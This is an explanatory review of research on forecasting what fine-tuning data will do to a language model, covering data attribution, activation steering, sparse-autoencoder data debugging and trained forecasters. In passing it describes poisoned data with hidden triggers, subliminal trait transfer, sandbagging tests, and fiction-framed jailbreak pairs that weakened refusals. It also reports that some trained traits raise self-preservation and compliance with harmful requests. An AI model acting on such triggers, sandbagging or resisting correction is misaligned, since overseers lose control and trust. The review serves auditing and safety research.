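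When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, which the LDS does not measure. Accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20%, because f is curved and MAGIC approximates it with a straight line. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reports that the score fell from 0.91 at 1% to 0.78 at 5% in its own CIFAR-10 experiment, but stayed above 0.99 at both sizes for a 92-million-parameter language model.

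All of these removals were random. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that they may be a poor guide to removing many closely related examples. Gunn's own method also records higher-order derivatives, which capture some of the curvature and some of the interactions between examples. Most of its computation happens before anyone chooses an output, so a developer could decide later which behaviour to ask about. So far, Gunn has checked the theory's main assumption only in small experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model.

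### What MAGIC costs and requires

Computing each metagradient takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as training on the same classifier, but their time hardly rises with the number of outputs, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. An auditor can average a measurement over 1,000 prompts and treat it as one output, but measuring each prompt separately requires 1,000 replays. At Olmo 3's training cost of $2.75 million, one metagradient of the full run would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million, if the method worked at that scale. Replaying only the fine-tuning would be far cheaper.

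The output must also be differentiable. The loss on a given text is differentiable, but the share of answers that a grader marks as dishonest is not. To get a differentiable output, Quirke and colleagues' library has a language model score a set of sampled answers, then builds a reinforcement learning loss from the scores. The metagradient is then the gradient of that loss, which is a stand-in for the rate of dishonest answers.

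Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weights barely change the metagradient, and many standard training procedures aren't. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY and used it on models with up to two billion parameters, adjusts the training procedure to make it smoother. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could also start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but this ignores the effect of the earliest data.

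### Long training runs

MAGIC's best results come from fairly short runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch, from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the numbers finite, but the LDS was then only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets tested per seed.

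Attribution worked much better over short stretches of the same kind of training. With a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed only the 100 steps after a saved checkpoint and got scores of 0.86 to 0.99. With the smaller model, the score over 400 steps was −0.08, although the batch size had changed too.

The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. This makes one run's scores a poor guide for choosing documents for the next. Broader patterns did repeat, such as which types of data contained the most influential blocks.

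Even those patterns can mislead, because a group's average score may not reveal the group's effect. Lee and colleagues continued training for eight passes over a dataset without worked examples of arithmetic, and the model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. The worked examples' average score was close to zero, which would suggest that the model could do without them, but that average combined very helpful and very harmful scores. The comparison is not clean, because the scores covered a much shorter stretch of training than the removal experiment and the worked examples shared the format of the test problems.

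*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that unrolled estimates become less accurate as the learning rate rises and as more training steps follow the example. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects of skipping an example in one step fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the learning rate was twelve times higher. Many approximate methods also assume a simpler optimizer than the one developers use. Correcting this assumption for GPT-2 raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. MAGIC avoids the assumption by differentiating through the actual optimizer, but its estimate is still linear.

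### Sharing replays between many outputs

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, from September 2026, introduces MAGE and SPELL, two methods for auditors who want predictions for many outputs. The metagradients of these outputs form a table with a row for each output and a column for each training example. MAGIC needs one replay per row. But a replay can also start from a mixture of outputs, such as output 1 plus twice output 2, and return the same mixture of their rows. If many outputs depend on the data in similar ways, a few well-chosen mixtures contain most of the information in the table.

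Both methods choose mixtures one at a time, then estimate each row as the closest combination of the mixtures measured so far. Finding that combination takes one extra forward pass through training per replay. MAGE chooses mixtures to minimize the total squared error across the table, so outputs with large effects have the most influence on its choices. SPELL rescales the rows so that every output counts equally, which suits the LDS because it averages over outputs.

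The experiments covered 500 outputs. The image classifier was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The 92-million-parameter language model started from a pretrained checkpoint, and the calculation covered only its fine-tuning on 2,048 passages from simple stories. The table gives the LDS for random removals of 1% of the data.

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 classifier | 92-million-parameter language model |
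| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SPELL beats the alternatives, but it gets only about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the replays. With 100 replays, SPELL scored 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for the language model after removals of 5%. MAGE ranks removals no better than random mixtures do, but it recovers the table much more accurately. Its relative error with 100 replays on CIFAR-10 was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for random mixtures. MAGE is therefore the better choice for finding the largest effects, and SPELL is better for predicting how removals affect a broad set of outputs.

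SPELL saves a lot of compute only in comparison with MAGIC. A hundred replays still take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, not counting the forward passes. With that much compute, a developer with a few dozen data sources could fit a datamodel to real training runs. SPELL makes more sense when the developer needs scores for individual examples and many outputs.

### The need for a first run

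All of these methods need a training run on the data before they can predict anything. MAGIC, MAGE and SPELL go back through the steps of that run, SOURCE uses several of its checkpoints, and influence functions and TRAK use the trained parameters. The methods can help a developer decide what to change in a second run. In principle, the first run can include candidate examples at weight zero, so that the metagradient estimates the effect of adding them, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested only removals.

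A developer who has only a base model and a new dataset has no training run to replay. The developer could skip the run and multiply the gradient of each new example by the gradient of the output at a single checkpoint. Lee and colleagues tried this shortcut on the same retraining tests they used for MAGIC's short stretches. It scored close to zero, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99.

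## Can a model's internal responses to a dataset show what training on it will do?

Before training, a developer can run the base model on the dataset, which takes much less compute than training on it. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. Some methods use these activations to estimate what training would do.

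An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Researchers can steer a model by adding one of these directions to its activations. Adding a "formal language" direction, for example, makes the model write more formally. If training on a dataset has much the same effect as steering in some direction, a developer might find that direction from the data and steer the base model with it to see roughly how training would change the model's behavior.

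### Does training act like steering?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a model's internal responses to a dataset can show what training on it will do. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection with it. For example, they told a language model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them, and the copy came to prefer cats too. Fine-tuning had shifted the copy's activations in much the same direction as the instruction had shifted the original's. Adding that shift to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the preference, and undoing it in the fine-tuned copy removed over half of the effect.

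Steering also predicted which preferences the copy would pick up. Across 16 animals, how often the steered model named the animal correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained copy did. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and training didn't produce those preferences either. For peacocks, steering worked, but training did not produce the preference after two passes through the data, though it did after ten. The activations predicted the direction of the effect, but its size depended on how long training lasted.

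Subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, and it did not appear with the simplest training algorithm. The directions also worked best on text from the model they came from. Blank and colleagues found each direction by comparing the original model with and without its instruction, which an auditor who has only the dataset cannot do.

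*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some broader support for examining a model's internals early in training. It reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in the pretraining of an Olmo 3 model, still steered the finished chat model.

### Data2Behavior

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues gave the name Data2Behavior to the task of predicting unintended behaviour from a base model and a dataset. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), has four steps:

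1. Run the base model on each training example and record the activation h_i at the last token, at every layer.
2. Average these over the n examples: h = (1/n) · Σ h_i.
3. Give the base model test questions, and at every layer replace each activation a with a + α · h, where α sets the strength.
4. Measure how often the answers show the behaviour. That rate is the prediction.

The averaging should cancel out what differs between examples and keep what they share, including faint traces of a bias. But the examples also share many features unrelated to the bias, such as being short answers to instructions. Steering researchers usually remove these shared features by subtracting the average for a contrasting set of texts. MDF uses only the training data, so it has no contrasting average to subtract.

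Wang and colleagues tested four datasets, each with a hidden bias towards one target: pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The panda dataset contained number lists, and the other three contained ordinary instructions with short answers. They asked each model for its favourite animal, leader or place and counted how often it named the target. To test safety, they used datasets of harmless instructions, with and without safety topics, and of secure and insecure computer code. They then measured the share of unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

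| Dataset | Before training | After training | MDF prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda bias | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| UK bias | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Reagan bias | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City bias | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Instructions with safety topics | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 |
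| Insecure code | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 |

MDF predicted the direction of the effect correctly for seven of the eight datasets, but it often got the size badly wrong. For Reagan, it predicted a rate of 22%, and the true rate was 98.4%. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted a panda rate of 23.2%, and the true rate was 63.4%. Wang and colleagues report better agreement on a third model, Gemma-3-12b-it.

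MDF also ranked the safety datasets poorly. It predicted a larger rise from the safety-topic instructions than from either kind of code, but those instructions had the smallest actual effect, about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

MDF does not simulate the general effect of fine-tuning, which may explain its failure on New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no planted bias cut the New York rate even further, to 0.8%. The biased data may therefore have pushed the model towards New York, as the model's activations suggested, while a much larger general effect of fine-tuning pushed it the other way.

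Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8. They describe their choice both as the value that gave the best result and as the value that brought out the behaviour most while the model still wrote coherently. If "best" meant closest to the trained model's result, they would have used the answer to make the prediction. The safety figures suggest that they did not, because α = 1 would have given more accurate predictions for both instruction datasets (43.25% and 46.90%) than the ones they report. However, choosing the value that maximizes the behaviour can never predict a fall, because the search includes α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

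Three simpler methods did worse. The keyword filter and the language model, GPT-4o, missed the other three biases as well as the Reagan bias, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and which bias to look for. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The third method, adding a random vector to the activations, did not predict the changes either.

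Subtracting the dataset's average instead of adding it is a more revealing check, because subtraction should make the model safer if the average contains a signal specific to unsafe behaviour. For the instructions without safety topics, subtraction at strength 2 left the unsafe rate almost unchanged at 40.35%, while addition raised it to 52.10%. For the instructions with safety topics, subtraction raised it to 48.00% and addition to 47.25%, so the rise predicted for this set probably came from disturbing the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour significantly changed a second in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, which is another reason to expect such false signals. Training on the data may not have the same side effects.

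### Compute, and mixed datasets

On Qwen3-14B, MDF took about 450 seconds on one GPU for each of two datasets, while fine-tuning took 2,519 and 1,708 seconds. On Gemma-3-12b-it, MDF took 708 and 657 seconds, while fine-tuning took 7,371 and 5,643. MDF therefore took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning, but the jobs were small, so it saved at most two hours on each.

Very few examples were enough. At α = 2, the average of four Reagan examples gave the same prediction, 17.6%, as the average of 256. This worked because every example came from the same biased source. If only a share p of the data is poisoned, then

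h = (1 − p) · (clean average) + p · (poisoned average)

At p = 1%, the poisoned examples contribute a hundredth as much as they would alone. Raising α doesn't help, because it amplifies the clean part equally, and Qwen3-14B began to produce repetitive nonsense at a strength of about 3. Wang and colleagues accept that mixed data would be harder. MDF judges a dataset as a whole, and they leave the identification of single examples to later work. (Concept Influence and probe-based attribution do use internal directions to score individual examples.)

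### Turning preference pairs into concepts

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, describes a method that splits a dataset's effect into separate concepts and traces each one to the examples responsible. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, the model-development platform it sells, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues give the technical details in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026).

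They worked mainly with Dolci, the open dataset used to train Olmo 3. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and used the result as the base model. They then tried to predict how DPO on Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs would change it.

To find concepts in its activations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, tends to be active on one kind of content, such as refusals or religious texts. The dictionary had about 65,000 features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that are often active together into 814 clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. The prediction then takes five steps:

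1. Run the model on both responses in every pair and record which features are active in each.
2. Group the pairs by topic, using the features of both responses without regard to which one was preferred.
3. For each pair and concept, count the concept's features that appear only in the chosen response, subtract the number that appear only in the rejected one, and divide by the number of features in the concept.
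4. Compare the average score within a topic group with the average over all other pairs.
5. Keep only the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

Suppose a "refusal" concept has ten features, and in one pair six of them appear only in the chosen response and one appears only in the rejected response. The pair scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If pairs about weapons average 0.5 and all other pairs average 0.1, the method predicts that DPO will promote refusals more on weapons than on other topics. Comparing the weapons average with zero would be misleading, because chosen responses may be longer and so contain more features of every kind.

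A companion analysis groups prompts that share a concept and compares the chosen and rejected responses within each group. This helps an auditor distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's main result is that the difference between chosen and rejected responses on each concept predicts how much that concept's activity in the model's own responses changes after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. This means the differences account for 90% of the variation in those changes, which Goodfire measured by sampling responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO. For the analysis that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58. Many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to detect.

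An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before DPO, but both quantities measure features, not behavior such as giving dangerous advice. The test prompts also came from the dataset itself, so the result doesn't show how well the predictions hold on other prompts. DPO trains the model to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, so we should expect some agreement. Counting words and formatting marks in the chosen and rejected responses might predict many of the same changes.

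A forecast can also have a high R² over many concepts and still be far off on one of them. Suppose there are 800 concepts and the actual changes have a standard deviation of 1, so the total squared variation is 800. An R² of 0.9 then allows a total squared error of 80. Eight predictions could each be off by three standard deviations, for a squared error of 72, if the rest were nearly perfect. If one of the eight is compliance with harmful requests, the forecast could have the wrong sign on the only concept a safety team cares about.

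### What the method found in Dolci

The most important finding was that DPO on Dolci weakened the model's refusals. The analysis had flagged pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a lawless world called Cyberia and find someone selling an illegal substance. After DPO, the model was more willing to help with a request it had previously refused, which was framed as research for a thriller and concerned illegally converting a handgun to fully automatic fire.

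The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released Dolci, published its own account of the work in September 2026 and attributed part of the regression to these examples. They may not explain all of it, because DPO seems to have reduced refusals in general. The model also refused harmless requests less often after DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues had the most success restoring the refusals with reward shaping, which leaves the data unchanged and adjusts the training objective according to how strongly a response expresses a given concept. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's gain in general ability.

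The prompt-based analysis turned up narrower problems:

- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the model gave many more web links after DPO, and nearly all of them were made up. The best intervention reduced their number significantly, but not to the level before DPO.
- **Physics flattery.** The model began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. General tests of sycophancy barely moved, so they would have missed this. The best intervention reduced the flattery on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant.
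- **Fish stories.** Some pairs rewarded writing fan fiction in which characters sitting in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

The method's clearest advantage over ordinary evaluation is that it can find unexpected behaviours, such as the fish stories, that probably no one would have written a test for in advance. But the researchers chose which cases to follow up, so we can't tell from them how many of the method's other warnings would be false alarms.

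Finding the relevant examples was also not enough to predict the effect of removing them. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out preference pairs that matched the questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the tendency from that data, and that other, related preference pairs strengthened it.

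### The goblin test

Bhalla and colleagues tested their interventions on a problem they had deliberately introduced into the training data. They rewrote 87,000 SFT responses and created 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of each dataset, to favor working the word "goblin" into unrelated answers. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of benchmark questions. Several interventions during DPO, including reward shaping, greatly reduced these mentions.

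This is much better evidence that the method can fix a known fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The researchers built their goblin detector from a separate set of answers written with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. The detector made no errors on a held-out test, but a text search for "goblin" would do about as well. They also planted four vaguer traits, such as overconfidence and excessive formality, and could suppress those too, again using detectors built for those traits.

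Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy or hard to detect in a model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models with the same planted behaviour and finds that how clearly it shows up there depends on how the researchers trained the models and generated the data. One successful goblin experiment therefore can't establish how well the method would find a fault that someone else had planted, let alone one that arose by accident.

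### What a base model cannot reveal

Both methods rely on the base model already representing the concept that training will strengthen. This is often a reasonable assumption for short fine-tuning jobs, as suggested by the animals that neither steering nor training could instil. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO alone could not teach a trait the model almost never showed without settings that damaged its general abilities, so they had to poison the SFT data. Longer training can create new concepts, so a reading taken early in pretraining could miss much of the effect of training.

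Training can also connect two familiar concepts in a new way. Suppose an attacker adds examples in which a meaningless string of letters causes the model to reveal passwords. The base model may already represent passwords, but it does not yet connect them with the string. MDF would show the problem only if the average activation made the model reveal passwords on ordinary test questions. A search by prompt might find these examples, but only if the string activates a recognizable feature.

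The sparse autoencoder's dictionary of concepts is also incomplete. It accounted for 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci's preference data, and an analysis of its features cannot detect anything in the remaining 17%. This may matter most for hidden traits, whose traces in the data are faint and have no obvious meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people cannot see such patterns and must use the model itself to locate them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents another method, SALVE, which recovers a written prompt that describes the trait hidden in a set of preference pairs, even when the pairs look unrelated to it.

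Outside auditors often cannot see the activations of a company's model. They could run the data through an open model instead if a dataset has much the same side effects in different models. Ye and colleagues used one small model to select 6,575 datasets, and found that 72% of them produced the same side effect in all five other models they tried. Among the datasets whose effects language models had failed to predict from the text, the share was 53%. An open model is therefore a less reliable substitute when reading the text fails, which is also when an auditor would most want to examine activations.

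## Can a language model forecast the effects of fine-tuning?

An auditor who cannot see a model's activations can still show the dataset to a language model and ask what training on it would do. In Ye and colleagues' study, a frontier model recognized side effects much better than machine learning researchers did. But an auditor usually also needs to forecast how much each of many behaviours will change, including some that nobody suspects.

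### Learning from finished fine-tuning runs

A language model can make such a forecast from general knowledge alone. Researchers can also train it on the results of real experiments:

1. Collect many fine-tuning datasets.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each one.
3. Put a set of test questions to every copy and record how it behaves.
4. Show a language model part of a dataset and a test question, and train it to predict the recorded result.
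5. Check its predictions on datasets that it has never seen.

Unlike a datamodel, a language model reads the examples themselves, so it can at least attempt a forecast for a dataset that has nothing in common with the earlier ones. The developer also needs to do the runs only once, however many datasets the forecaster later assesses. The main risk is that a new dataset may affect the model in a way that no earlier one did, in which case the forecast may be wrong but still fluent and plausible.

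A forecaster can also score well without having learned anything about datasets. Suppose fine-tuning on almost any data makes a model refuse fewer requests. A forecaster that always predicts fewer refusals will usually be right, but it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. Tests therefore need to compare the forecaster with a simple rule that ignores the dataset.

### Training a model to predict itself

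The simplest substitute for fine-tuning is in-context learning, which means putting some of the training examples in the prompt and seeing how the model then answers other questions. One research team found that this often fails when the questions differ from the examples. Their main case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Putting the same examples in the prompt does not produce this effect.

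The team then trained the original model to answer as a fine-tuned copy would. For example, a copy fine-tuned on bad career advice might recommend putting everything into the stock market when asked how much to invest. The original model, given the career examples in its prompt, might decline to give unethical advice. Training pushes the original towards the copy's answer, with those examples still in its prompt. After many such cases, it should be able to read examples from a new dataset and answer as if it had trained on them.

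The experiment used 100 areas of advice, such as careers, education and finance. The forecaster learned from 2,500 pairs drawn from fifty of these areas, each matching an area of fine-tuning data with an area of questions. The tests used pairs in which the fine-tuning data, the questions or both came from the other fifty. A language model graded the harmfulness of the predicted and actual answers from 0 to 100, and the team measured the typical gap between the grades.

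Qwen-3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a smaller gap than every other forecasting method in all three kinds of test. The other methods included in-context learning without the extra training, and two rules that used real answers from fine-tuned copies but shuffled them so they no longer matched the right pair of areas. Beating those two rules suggests that the forecaster was using the content of the dataset.

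For a model with half a billion parameters, the forecaster was less accurate than both shuffling rules, mostly because it misjudged the general level of harm. One of those rules was almost as accurate as the real results for this model, so the choice of training data evidently made little difference and left the forecaster little to predict.

Anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could guess that a model trained on bad career advice will also give bad financial advice. The team therefore tested the forecaster on trivial preferences and beliefs, where the connections are looser. For instance, a model trained to say that its dream job is being an artist may also say that it handles stress with creative activities. The forecaster, using Qwen3-14B, did well here too.

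Forecasting was less accurate on a stranger example. A small Qwen model was fine-tuned to give place names such as Danzig, the former German name of a city now in Poland. When asked about international aggression, it then named Poland as the country that suffers most and Germany as the aggressor. When the examples were only in its prompt, the model named Ukraine and Russia. A forecaster trained on quite different subjects predicted Belgium and Montenegro, which were neither the usual answers nor the ones the fine-tuned model gave.

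The researchers warn that they have not tested the method on generalization that people would find hard to predict. They tried to recreate several known surprises, including nine from an earlier paper, but none appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters, which they suspected were too small. Size can't be the only obstacle, because Wang and colleagues' Reagan dataset had a large effect on a model with 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also used a small model to find thousands of datasets with surprising side effects, and these datasets could now be used for the missing test.

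### Transluce's oversight model

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has a much broader plan. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one model on many experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions about how the second behaves. It would learn to predict the results of fine-tuning and of other interventions, such as changing the prompt and steering the activations.

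The researchers would write each experiment as a short Python program and mark the quantities they care about as outputs. The oversight model would learn to predict some of the outputs from the others. Steinhardt's main example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label that calls them a safety test, and outputs the kind of task and whether the model performed worse with the label.

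The same format suits dataset edits. A program could fine-tune a model on a dataset, ask it 200 questions, and output a description of the data and the share of dishonest answers. An auditor could ask a language model to predict the share from the description. The auditor might find it even more useful to start with a high share and ask for the description, since this would be a search for data that makes models dishonest. The self-prediction team suggests a similar reversal, in which a developer asks what to change in a dataset to avoid a particular side effect.

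Steinhardt plans to train the oversight model in stages. It would first learn from a large collection of programs and their results, based on existing research papers. Reinforcement learning would then teach it to reason through harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Finally, fine-tuning would teach it to turn questions in ordinary language into testable programs.

Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program always gives its true output. This is an advantage over human labels, but the program can still measure the wrong thing. If the model that grades the answers misses subtle dishonesty, the oversight model will learn to predict the grader's mistaken verdicts. Fine-tuning a model also takes far longer than sampling a few answers from it, so fine-tuning experiments could end up as a small part of the training data.

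Two relevant studies followed in November 2026. Transluce's *Research* page dates *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, the study by Ye and colleagues, to November 4 and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* to November 6.

### How training for one trait changes others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) report a large test of forecasts about side effects. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and claiming to be sentient. For each trait, they fine-tuned three models on 50 responses that displayed it, then measured all 24 traits in the fine-tuned models. They call a change in any trait other than the trained one "spillover". For seven traits, they also trained the models to show less of the trait.

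The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = (average of x after training for A − average of x before) / σ

Here x = log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5)/101 and s is the score. σ is the standard deviation of x for trait B across the original model and its fine-tuned versions. This formula for x stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise in score from 90 to 99 changes x almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90.

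Some apparently harmless training had worrying effects in all three models. Training them to cooperate made them more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84) and more punitive (+0.62). Training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to reason from moral rules raised it by 0.57. Developers would want to know about such effects before training, and few would guess them from the trait's name.

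Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting the spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average spillover when the same model trains for other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to display the trait | 0.58 |
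| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 (best version) | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to promote no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The comparisons are not perfectly matched. For example, Claude's forecasts also covered training for less of a trait, and prediction from instructions was possible for only two of the models. But the gap between actual experiments and Claude's forecasts is large.

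Claude could read the trait definitions, test questions and scoring instructions, but not the results. The researchers tried ten prompts, most of which told Claude to assume a particular theory of how spillover works. None clearly beat asking for predictions without specifying a method. Repeated runs of one prompt without a theory gave correlations from 0.29 to 0.35, so small differences between prompts mean little.

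The models were worse than Claude at forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning. Each model predicted whether fine-tuning it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, sometimes after seeing five of the training examples. Hunter and colleagues report 60% accuracy for these predicted directions, compared with 64% for Claude's. A model not trained for this task apparently has no great advantage in predicting its own changes, at least at these sizes. The self-prediction method trains this skill directly, but it has not been tried on these traits.

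The average spillover from other traits beat Claude's forecasts by a wide margin, even though it ignores which trait the developer is training for. Much of the effect of fine-tuning was evidently the same whatever the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its base version, showing less care for the user and refusing fewer harmful requests. Claude could not have accounted for this pattern, because it had no earlier results and gave one forecast for all three models. A forecaster given a few earlier runs on the same model might do considerably better.

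The study also qualifies the earlier finding about in-context learning. Eight examples in the prompt predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.67 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 for the chat-trained version. Prompting with examples, which takes little compute, may therefore be a useful test for a base model but not for a chat-trained one.

All these correlations partly reflect cases that are easy to predict. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by definition, and the training responses never display one trait alone. Hunter and colleagues also did only one run for each combination, so they could not separate the effect of the data from chance differences between runs.

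### The forecasting contest

Before the group released its data, it invited others to predict the results of its fine-tuning experiments. Entrants could upload their own numbers or write a theory of spillover, which Claude turned into numbers. The full grid had 1,152 cells, covering 24 trained traits, 24 measured traits and two directions of training. The group scored entries on a subset of its experiments, averaging each entry's rank correlations for the two directions.

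*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026), by a member of the group, reports the scores of 16 entries. Only two came from outside the group, which prepared the other 14 predictions itself. The highest possible score was about 0.85, and a forecast with no information would have scored within about 0.05 of zero.

An outside entry called Quine came first with 0.36, but 672 of its cells were blank. The organizer had intended a blank to mean "no change", but the scoring code dropped blank cells, so Quine was scored only on the cells it had filled in. When blanks count as zero, Quine's score falls to 0.28 and no other entry's score changes. Quine then drops to fifth place, and the human-psychology forecast leads with 0.30.

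To see why the rule matters, suppose eight cells all have different true changes, and an entrant fills in only the largest rise and the largest fall, in the right order. The score is a perfect 1 if blanks are dropped, but 0.76 if they count as zero, because the other six predictions are then tied in the middle.

Counting blanks as zero is the fairer way to rank a forecaster that left blanks against others that answered everything, because dropping blanks means an entrant could gain by skipping the hard cells. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how reliable a forecaster is when it does answer, if a blank means "I don't know". The choice of rule changes the winner, but Quine and the group's leading forecasts were within measurement error of each other either way. Under both rules, the best entries did clearly better than chance but got less than half of the possible score.

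### Predicting surprises

A correlation of 0.3 across hundreds of trait pairs can come mostly from plausible guesses. The human-psychology forecast predicted effects on narcissism and power-seeking well, and these traits behave in models somewhat as they do in people. For effects on self-preservation, its correlation was −0.14, slightly worse than chance. Self-preservation was also the worrying trait that harmless training most often raised. The forecast also predicted that cooperation training would make models more agreeable and less willing to help with harmful requests, but it did the opposite. For certainty training, the forecast predicted almost no change in agreeableness, which fell by 2.2 on average.

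Testers therefore need to score forecasts separately on cases where a sensible first guess is wrong. A forecaster probably needs to train on such cases too. Otherwise it can get a low average error by learning the ordinary pattern, and its training data will include few of the exceptions that matter most in an audit. The self-prediction team suggests picking datasets for which in-context learning and fine-tuning give the most different answers.

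The forecaster also has to consider the whole dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, with a prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to its rate before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but did not change under an ordinary one.

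Their explanation is that the prompt and the task always appear together in the poisoned data, so nothing there ties the bad behaviour to the prompt in particular. When clean examples separate the two, the prompt becomes a trigger. A forecaster that is given five examples, or that evaluates each source separately, could easily miss this. It would need information about what else is in the mixture and how much of it there is.

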